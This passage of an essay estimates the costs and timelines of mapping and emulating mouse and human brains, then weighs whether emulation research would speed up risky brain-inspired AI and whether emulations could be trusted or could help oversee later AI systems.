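PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in May 2025, addresses this by using the shape of the whole neuron. It generates many ways to join the fragments, then uses a network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to reject shapes that look biologically implausible. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an increase in proofreading speed of up to 84-fold. If that applied to a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's 100,000 person-years would fall to about 1,200, at a cost of $80 million to $250 million. Schons gives the speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres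 an hour. If that means an hour of human work, the total for a mouse brain would still fall to about 3,700 person-years.

However, PATHFINDER was tested on high-quality images of mouse cortex, and it may do worse on poorer images or in other regions. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) reports a more modest result in the male fly, where its program could provide 90 percent of the value of one proofreading procedure while cutting the cost by 80 percent.

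Proofreading was still holding the field back in mid-2026, when Brown, Farkas and colleagues called it the "rate-limiting step" in *ConnectomeBench2* (2026). They released more than 716,000 decisions by expert proofreaders, from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps, for others to use in training and testing programs. There is good reason to expect further gains, because every correction people make can help train software to take over the work.

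### Protein barcodes and missing slices

E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method, called PRISM, uses viruses to give each neuron a random combination of up to 18 proteins, which serves as a barcode. Researchers expand the tissue, stain it for a few proteins at a time, photograph it, wash out the stain and repeat. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a pilot study of mouse hippocampus, the barcodes let software trace a labelled neuron eight times as far before making an error.

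Software can also use the barcodes to match axons across a gap where a slice is missing, which could matter a great deal for large brains. According to Payne and colleagues, nobody has traced neurons through a block of sliced tissue that measures a full millimetre in all three dimensions, and a mouse brain is equivalent to about 500 such blocks.

The pilot falls well short of a whole brain. The eightfold gain applies only to neurons that took up the viruses, and it is relative to the same tissue with a single label, so it doesn't show that PRISM beats the best electron microscopy. About 80 percent of the cells had a unique barcode, but 18 proteins allow only 262,143 combinations, so in a mouse brain an average of at least 267 neurons would share each one. Software could often separate those neurons by position, and E11 Bio hopes to reach millions or billions of combinations. But E11 Bio also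 has to get the viruses into nearly every neuron, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that a promising virus injected into the blood reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells.

The pilot also needed seven rounds of staining and imaging. If every round took as long as a LICONN scan, the fast microscopes in the table would need about 46 microscope-years for a mouse instead of 6.6. Researchers could save time by photographing the barcodes at lower resolution.

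### Storing the images

At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a mouse brain would take up about one exabyte, or a million terabytes. Payne estimates that storing the raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, which is more than Wellcome's budget for taking them. Images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of all the world's digital storage in 2025, by Zanichelli and colleagues' figure.

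The Allen Institute says that these data sizes make it "impossible" to image an entire human brain with electron microscopes, and is instead working on a lower-resolution map of the brain's larger axons. Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic, because researchers have already compressed brain images by a factor of 128 without making the reconstruction worse. That would shrink the human dataset to about 20 exabytes and reduce Payne's storage bill for a mouse to around $8 million. Zanichelli and colleagues report that large commercial data centres can store up to several exabytes each, so a well-funded project could probably spread the human images over a number of them. But the compressed images must preserve every detail an emulation needs, and nobody yet knows which details those are. Barcodes make tracing easier, but each extra colour adds to the data that must be stored.

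### The estimates side by side

E11 Bio aims to produce a complete map of a mouse brain in five years for $100 million, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. Payne expects later mouse brain maps to cost tens of millions of dollars each, or perhaps only $10 million, once somebody has paid for the development and the microscopes.

IFP's essay budgets $150 million for the five-brain project, or $30 million per brain. Equipment accounts for $50 million of the total and running costs for $100 million. The schedule is very ambitious, since the pilot map planned for the first year is about 1,000 times the size of PRISM's pilot, which covered 0.01 cubic millimetres.

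| Estimate | Cost | Basis | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICrONS, one cubic millimetre (2016) | $100 million | Reported size of the programme | Most of the proofreading |
| Wellcome, first mouse (2023) | $8–22 billion | Electron microscopes and mostly manual correction | Later advances in software |
| E11 Bio, first mouse (2024) | $100 million | The developer's target | Any allowance for barcodes failing to scale |
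| Payne, later mice (2024) | $10 million to tens of millions each | Cost of one more brain | Development and microscopes |
| IFP, five small mammals | $150 million | Proposed budget | Experiments to test what the maps suggest |
| Human brain, low figure | $4 billion | 16,000 fast microscopes | Everything except the microscopes |
| Schons, first human map (2026) | About $100 billion | A mouse map multiplied by 1,000 | Recordings of brain activity |

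The low mouse estimates come from people who are developing the technology or want funding to use it. The estimates could still be right, and PATHFINDER has made a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars quite plausible. But $30 million per brain requires fast optics, reliable barcodes and nearly automatic proofreading to work together, and so far researchers have demonstrated these only separately and mostly in small volumes.

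Sampling ten separate cubic millimetres would be much cheaper, though ten may not be enough to establish general rules. Together they equal 2 percent of a mouse brain, which at Wellcome's prices would cost between $160 million and $440 million, nearly all of it for proofreading. If PATHFINDER's gain held up, the total would be about $25 million. Samples that also included recordings from living animals would cost more. The project recording and mapping a single zebrafish larva has cost more than $10 million since 2019, according to Schons, though later ones should be cheaper.

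### The cost of finding learning rules

Both routes need the brain's learning rules, and the cost of measuring them is even less certain. Researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in a controlled way, then preserve them and measure how their synapses have changed. Each dish yields only one measurement, because preserving the cells kills them.

Testing 5,000 types of neuron with 20 patterns of stimulation, and checking the results after ten different lengths of time, would require a million measurements. If each cost $30 to $100 for materials and microscope time, the total would be $30 million to $100 million. Learning also depends on neuromodulators, and testing ten chemical conditions to account for them would raise the total to between $300 million and $1 billion. Repeating every test ten times would raise it to between $3 billion and $10 billion.

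These prices are rough guesses. The number of measurements matters more, and it depends on how regular the learning rules are. If a few rules cover most neurons, the work could cost far less than a mouse connectome. Some delay is unavoidable even with more money, because the neurons take one to three months to mature. Cells in a dish may not learn as they would in a brain, so researchers would have to check the results in living animals.

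Researchers can't yet replace these experiments by simulating the chemistry atom by atom. Zanichelli and colleagues note that such simulations usually cover at most a few millionths of a second, while even the opening of an ion channel can take thousands of times longer.

Once researchers knew the rules, they could probably reuse most of them for every brain. Learning the rules would add to the cost of the scan in an emulation project, and could take up most of the budget for engineers who sample tissue.

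### Running an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues examined two cases near the lower end, one with very simple neurons and one that divides each neuron into five parts. In both cases, they found that a single modern chip could run a fly brain and a small cluster could run a mouse brain. A human brain would need one of the largest clusters in existence.

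Memory is a bigger problem than calculation. A human brain has about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses. If a computer stores four numbers for each synapse, at four bytes per number, it needs

1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 16 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

or 2.7 petabytes. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, one of the larger AI chips of 2025, has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so an emulation would need about 9,400 of them just to hold the synapses. Neither of Zanichelli and colleagues' cases includes long-term learning. If learning doubled the information stored for each synapse, the number of chips would rise to about 19,000. Schons arrives at a similar figure, 20,000 chips, for a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons.

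The chips also have to exchange signals constantly. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, so an hour of brain activity would have taken three to five days to simulate. Schons says the chips spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another. The model also had far fewer synapses per neuron than a real brain, and its wiring was largely guessed from an MRI scan.

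Programmers can save a lot of calculation by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Most neurons fire just a few times a second, while a conventional simulation updates everything 10,000 times a second. But the computer still has to store the state of every idle synapse, so this saves far less memory than calculation.

It would also be hard to run an emulation much faster than a real brain. If each step of the simulation covers 100 microseconds of brain activity, then at normal speed thousands of chips have 100 microseconds to compute the step and exchange the results. At ten times normal speed they have 10 microseconds, and at 100 times they have one microsecond, which is about as long as a single message between machines can take. Unless the hardware changes substantially, a human emulation would probably think at most a few times as fast as a person.

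If each chip rented for $2 an hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. Suppose someone needs a 2,000-word memo that takes a person three hours to write.

| Who writes the memo | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| A human expert at $200 an hour | $600 |
| A human emulation running at normal speed | $120,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, at $40 per million tokens | 12 cents |

The cost given for the model covers only the text of the memo. Even if reasoning through the problem took 100 times as many tokens, the cost would be $12. Fable 5.2 can't do everything a human expert can, but for the work it can do, an emulation would cost more.

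Emulations would get cheaper as hardware improved, though perhaps slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the speed at which chips read and write memory has grown by a factor of about 1.6 every two years, compared with about 3 for the speed of calculation. If the cost of running an emulation fell at the slower rate, it would take about 23 years to match the rate of an expert who charges $200 an hour. Researchers might lower the cost sooner by finding a simpler model that behaves the same way, but they would have to show that it kept whatever made the emulation useful.

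Tissue sampling avoids this expense. An AI system that used a learning rule from the cortex wouldn't have to reproduce 170 trillion synapses, and engineers could adapt the rule to the chips they had.

### When could it happen?

Payne set the earliest target for a complete mouse map, predicting in December 2024 that it could be ready in five years. E11 Bio planned to increase the volume it images about tenfold each year. It would need a 50,000-fold increase from the 0.01 cubic millimetres it reported in October 2025 to cover a mouse brain. At that rate, this would take 4.7 years, until mid-2030. Public funders are more cautious. According to Schons, a programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 aims to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

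An emulation takes longer than a map, because researchers also need to work out how the neurons behave. Schons offers these estimates, based on trends and conversations with experts:

| Emulation | Cost | Date | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or zebrafish larva | About $100 million | Three to eight years from 2026 | Not given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten times the cost and ten more years |
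| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Ten times the cost and 20 to 50 more years |

Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic. They depend on researchers first succeeding with a small animal and then learning to infer how a mammal's neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. They also depend on mapping becoming cheaper, because the tens of billions of dollars given for a human emulation is less than Schons's estimate for a human map at current prices. The result would be a generic brain assembled from many individuals' data, without any one person's memories.

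Schons doubts that AI will speed this up as much as some people expect. Software can take over proofreading, but tissue still has to soak in chemicals and be photographed by microscopes. Even with the faster optics, scanning a human brain in a year would take 16,000 microscopes, and doing it in three months would take 64,000. Very capable AI might design better microscopes, but somebody would still have to build them, test them on animals and check whether the scans had captured the right information.

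Schons's main estimate is that a human emulation would arrive more than ten years after the mid-2030s, when Marblestone guessed that AI might transform the world. A mouse connectome could easily arrive before then, and ten well-proofread samples of cortex could be ready within a few years if someone funded them now.

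## Whether work on emulation would produce brain-inspired AI first

A human emulation is probably decades away, but researchers trying to build one would learn a lot about brains. Some people who worry about AI risk expect AI developers to use that knowledge to build brain-inspired AI long before anyone runs an emulation. They conclude that emulation research may do more harm than good.

The worry dates back to at least 2011, when the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, held a two-day workshop after its Singularity Summit. According to *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the workshop's report, the group's best guess about whole-brain emulation (WBE) was that "humanity should not accelerate WBE-related tech". Participants thought such work would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner and so lower the chance of a good outcome.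 They put that chance at roughly 14 percent if AI came before emulation, but acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had collected these guesses.

Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, discussed this problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a 2014 article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he predicted that emulation efforts would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a distorted copy of a human mind. Neuromorphic AI is his term for AI that borrows some of the brain's design without copying a brain accurately enough to emulate it.

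### From partial progress to harm

The full argument has five steps:

1. Researchers will solve the problems of emulation gradually, and some of them much sooner than others.
2. AI developers don't need all the solutions. A few could make AI much more capable.
3. The solutions will reach AI developers, even if the people who found them try to keep them secret.
4. Emulation research will supply this knowledge much sooner than AI developers could get it, or do without it, otherwise.
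5. Getting more capable AI sooner, with a design taken partly from brains, is more dangerous than waiting.

The first step in the argument, that emulation research would yield partial knowledge of the brain before a complete emulation, is hard to dispute. Neuroscientists can already model the responses of many neurons over milliseconds fairly well, but they know much less about how gene activity and new proteins change those responses over hours or days. Real scanning projects also scan small pieces first, although one could imagine a project that yields no data until its last month and then a whole brain at once.

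A project that tried to avoid the second step by copying a whole brain without explaining how it works would still be able to copy a small piece of cortex, and would have to do so to test its method. Another option is to leave out learning and emulate only the brain's fast electrical activity, as Davidad's plan probably would. This would avoid giving AI developers the brain's learning rules, but the emulation couldn't learn anything new. AI developers would want largely the same knowledge that would make an emulation most useful.

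One participant in the online discussion doubted that a good model of a neuron would help much in building brain-inspired AI, just as having a good transistor isn't enough for an engineer to work out how to build an intelligent machine. Another replied that evolution had optimised neurons for building intelligence and that researchers could learn from the brain how to put them together. The small gains from wiring AI like a fly's brain give the sceptic some support, although those experiments didn't test the brain's own learning rules.

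The third step is also plausible. A secret project would have to keep many people quiet for many years. Byrnes guesses in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* that a period with emulations but no other brain-like AI would last "at most a couple years". Some developers are already looking for this kind of knowledge. Flourish, a company reportedly with $500 million in funding, wants to collect brain data to discover the brain's core algorithm. Not all supporters of emulation want to prevent the transfer, either. Schons describes emulations as a tool for studying the computational solutions that nature has found, "so that we might deploy them elsewhere".

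The fifth step is that brain-inspired (neuromorphic) AI would be especially dangerous. There are two main reasons to think so: it would be messier than AI built from scratch, and it would not be a faithful copy of a person. Eth's 2017 comparison of the safety of three routes to human-level AI notes Bostrom's view that the neuromorphic route is the least safe of them.

The second reason is that where researchers can't measure a property of the brain, they may fill the gap by training a model until it performs well, as Lappalainen's team did with the fly's visual system. It is much easier to check that the result is useful than to check that it works as a human brain does. Each round of training would make a human emulation built this way more capable, but not necessarily more human. It might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then behave less like one as its artificial learning methods took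 over.

The fourth step is the weakest. Brain-inspired AI could easily arrive before emulation even if emulation research had little effect on when either arrived. To show serious harm, critics also have to show that AI developers would otherwise wait a long time for the knowledge this research produces, or for something equally good.

### The one-day estimate

A rough estimate from 2026 tries to measure that difference. It concludes that spending $100 million on emulation would bring forward advanced AI by about a day:

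0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The first number, neuroscience's share of the credit for AI progress, is 3 percent. It comes partly from a list of 20 major innovations. Only two, artificial neural networks and convolutional networks, clearly depended on neuroscience, and both date from before 1990. Five others, including temporal-difference learning and experience replay, have weaker links to it. The remaining 13, including transformers, have none. AI companies' spending also suggests a low figure, because they would presumably put far more money into neuroscience if they expected it to help.

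The second number is the share of relevant research that $100 million would buy. The world spends perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion a year on neuroscience relevant to how brains compute, so $100 million is about 7 percent of the annual total. With the estimate's lowest and highest plausible figures, the result ranges from 0.2 to 4 days.

The calculation assumes that the future will resemble the past. But the spillover argument also predicts that neuroscience would have contributed little so far, because researchers have made only limited progress with the brain. On that view, its contribution will rise sharply once they can emulate useful parts of the brain, so a list of past innovations can't settle the question.

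It also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation is no more likely to help AI than a dollar spent on other research into how the brain computes. This is doubtful, because an emulation that can learn requires the brain's learning rules, and few other projects depend on them as much.

Rare breakthroughs matter too. The estimate allows for a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery in neuroscience that speeds up AI by five years. That works out to a 10 percent contribution instead of 3, and gives about 2.6 days. But suppose $100 million had even a 1 percent chance of buying such a discovery by itself. The expected effect would be

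0.01 × 5 × 365 ≈ 18 days,

made up of a 99 percent chance of no change and a small chance of losing five years. Someone worried about catastrophe might care a lot about that small chance.

The effect also depends on the size of the project. By the original arithmetic, $10 billion would bring AI forward by about 11 weeks, and a human emulation might cost several times $10 billion. The estimate of one day for $100 million is far too precise, but an effect of days or weeks seems reasonable. Critics who expect an effect of years need a specific reason to think that emulation research will find something AI developers can't do without.

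### Scanning before understanding

Supporters of emulation might avoid part of the problem by scanning brains before anyone understands them. If complete maps of human brains already existed when researchers worked out how the cortex learns, work on an emulation could start immediately. Byrnes thinks emulation and other brain-like AI might then arrive at nearly the same time.

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Davidad estimates that scanning a human brain and spinal cord in ten years would take about 600,000 of the light microscopes he had in mind in 2023, at a cost of $120 billion. The alternative is a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, which penetrate deep into tissue and so allow much faster imaging. If engineers could make this imaging another ten times faster, about 300 synchrotron beamlines could complete the scan in the same ten years for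 $3 billion.

But X-rays can distinguish very few labelled molecules. An X-ray scan would be enough only if researchers could infer the receptors at a synapse from its size and the type of cell. Davidad suggests learning this relationship by applying the slower light-based method to samples from every brain area. This is one way tissue sampling could help emulation.

Byrnes expects AI developers to have an advantage even if complete maps are available. They could replace any part of the brain they didn't understand with an artificial component, whereas researchers trying to emulate a brain would have to get that part right. The maps might also lack information that memories depend on. If the best way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip differed from how neurons run them, researchers would also have to translate a person's memories into the new form, and might lose some.

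Scanning first still has a safety advantage, because a map of the cortex gives only indirect evidence about how it learns. The "detail-first" strategy that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend loses some of this advantage, because researchers would learn how neurons behave in small animals well before they had a map of a human brain.

Robin Hanson argues in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that emulation doesn't require understanding the brain as a whole. He was answering the writer Tim Lee, who had argued that software can emulate a computer only because engineers designed the computer to follow an exact specification. Since nobody designed the brain that way, Lee thought any model of it must leave out details that matter, and he expected the resulting errors to grow as they do in a weather forecast. Hanson replied that the brain, unlike weather, evolved to process signals. He pointed out that people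 can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with neurotransmitters. He concluded that researchers would need only "decent models of each cell type as a signal processor".

If Hanson is right, an emulation project might never discover why the cortex is arranged as it is, and so would produce less that AI researchers could use. But an emulation that can learn would still need the rules by which synapses change, which are the most important findings for brain-inspired AI.

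Partial knowledge of the brain has already helped AI, since convolutional networks grew out of a few facts about the visual cortex. Brains may still be too tangled for partial knowledge of many finer details to help, but nobody can know in advance that this is true of the learning rules.

### What each route gives to AI

The purpose of sampling the cortex is to give AI developers useful learning rules, whereas emulation research would help them only as a side effect. An emulation project could in principle succeed without teaching them anything, though that is unlikely in practice. Sampling would also cost far less and could produce results sooner. Anyone who opposes emulation research because its findings could spill over into AI should therefore object even more strongly to sampling.

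The danger also depends on what researchers are trying to learn.

| Knowledge | Does an emulation need it? | Likely value to AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring of the cortex | Yes | Small, if the wiring mostly records what one animal learned |
| How each type of neuron responds over milliseconds | Yes | Small, because AI works well with much simpler units |
| How synapses change over hours and days | Yes, if it is to learn | Possibly large |
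| How the brain calculates rewards | Not if researchers copy the circuits accurately | Large for shaping an AI's goals, uncertain for its abilities |

Because of differences like these, Byrnes wants researchers to work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce human social instincts before they work out how the cortex learns, ideally very long before. If they understood the cortex first, people would have the algorithms for a powerful AI and might want to make it compassionate, but wouldn't know how. He also wants researchers to work out how the cortex learns as late as possible, to leave more time for AI safety research.

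He thinks neuroscience is tackling problems in the wrong order. Nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They ask how a reward signal changes what the brain has learned, whereas he wants to know how the brain calculates the reward. The cortex is probably also the easier problem, since its circuits are more uniform. Researchers have studied the hypothalamic circuits for hunger in detail because they matter for obesity, but most other hypothalamic circuits aren't linked to a disease that attracts funding.

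Byrnes still supports brain mapping, because he expects it to help much more with the steering circuits than with the cortex. He especially wants human maps, because human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. But if Marblestone is right that a connectome could also narrow down how the cortex learns, the same maps would help researchers understand both the steering circuits and cortical learning sooner.

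### Would an emulation be trustworthy?

People concerned about AI risk have often hoped that emulation would come first. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports that in an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would be a safer way to reach general AI. People already know a lot about human psychology, so they could choose carefully whom to copy and design institutions that gave the copies good incentives. Many copies running at high speed could then help monitor later, less human-like AI systems.

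*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's book, summarises three possible benefits along with his doubts:

- People understand how humans behave. But they know much less about how a modified emulation would behave, and engineers can design other AI to be understandable.
- An emulation would inherit human values. But keeping those values may take a more accurate copy than doing useful work does, and people often behave badly.
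- The change to a world with superintelligence might be slower, which would make it easier to control. But a slower change would also make it more likely that many competing powers emerged, which Bostrom considers bad.

Accuracy is especially important. Hanson thinks an emulation that behaved like a person on mild drugs would be good enough for most jobs, but few people would want to put such a person in charge of a superintelligent machine. Small errors in an emulation's learning rules might change its personality over time, as long-term drug use can, and employers might not notice or care.

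Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, considers how to deal with imperfect copies. Emulations could multiply very quickly if computing power were plentiful, so Shulman says it would be reassuring if the first ones in wide use were mentally stable, humane and loyal to the existing order or to humanity. Even emulations that started out with these traits might lose them. Making someone much more intelligent is a far bigger change than giving them a drug, and power could corrupt a person who remained sane. Preventing reckless modifications might require strict regulation or a monopoly on the technology, which would carry its own dangers.

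Emulation would not remove the risk from other AI either. Bostrom expects a second transition, in which emulations or their owners build more powerful artificial minds. Emulations might handle it better than biological humans, because they could think faster and would be closer in ability to the new AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that the overall effect was unclear once the second was included.

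Participants in the 2011 workshop discussion disagreed about whether emulations would give safety researchers an advantage. One pointed out that faster minds would speed up dangerous AI research as much as safety research, unless safety-minded groups controlled most of the emulations. Another replied that whoever controlled them would already have enormous power and so little reason to rush. This argument is reasonable if one careful group is far ahead, but much less so if several are competing.

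### What changed by late 2026

One question left unanswered in the 2023 discussion of Davidad's plan was whether short AI timelines might have made moot the concern that emulation and unsafe brain-inspired AI depend on the same technology. Progress since then makes this more likely, because AI systems built without brain maps already do some difficult intellectual work at or above human level. AI developers therefore have less need of the knowledge that emulation research might release.

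The concern remains that work on emulation would produce brain-inspired AI first. AI developers are probably less likely to need a discovery from neuroscience than they once were, but if language models and their successors stall, as Byrnes expects, a learning rule from the brain might supply what they lack. Developers could also use a partial discovery much faster now, because capable AI can write and test the software needed to try it.

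The safety case for emulation has weakened more. Emulations can't supervise the first human-level AI if they arrive years after it, and at current hardware prices they would cost far more to run than today's AI. Even with superhuman AI to help, the first human emulation would probably take about a year, because some of the laboratory work can't be rushed and researchers would want to succeed with a mouse first. AI would keep improving during that year unless governments or companies agreed to stop.

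Emulation therefore looks most useful during a pause in AI development. The estimate that produced the one-day figure also considers this case. It assumes that $100 million spent now would make emulations available about 0.3 months sooner, out of the 12 months needed to build them. The time saved matters only if the pause would otherwise have collapsed just before they were ready. If h is the chance of collapse per month, the probability of that is roughly

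h × 0.3 × e^(−12h).

This peaks at about 0.9 percent, when h is 1/12. If the pause is more stable, emulations will probably be ready in time even without the money, and if it is less stable, it will probably collapse too early for the money to help. The figure of 0.3 months is a guess, but the gain would stay small even if the true saving were several times larger.
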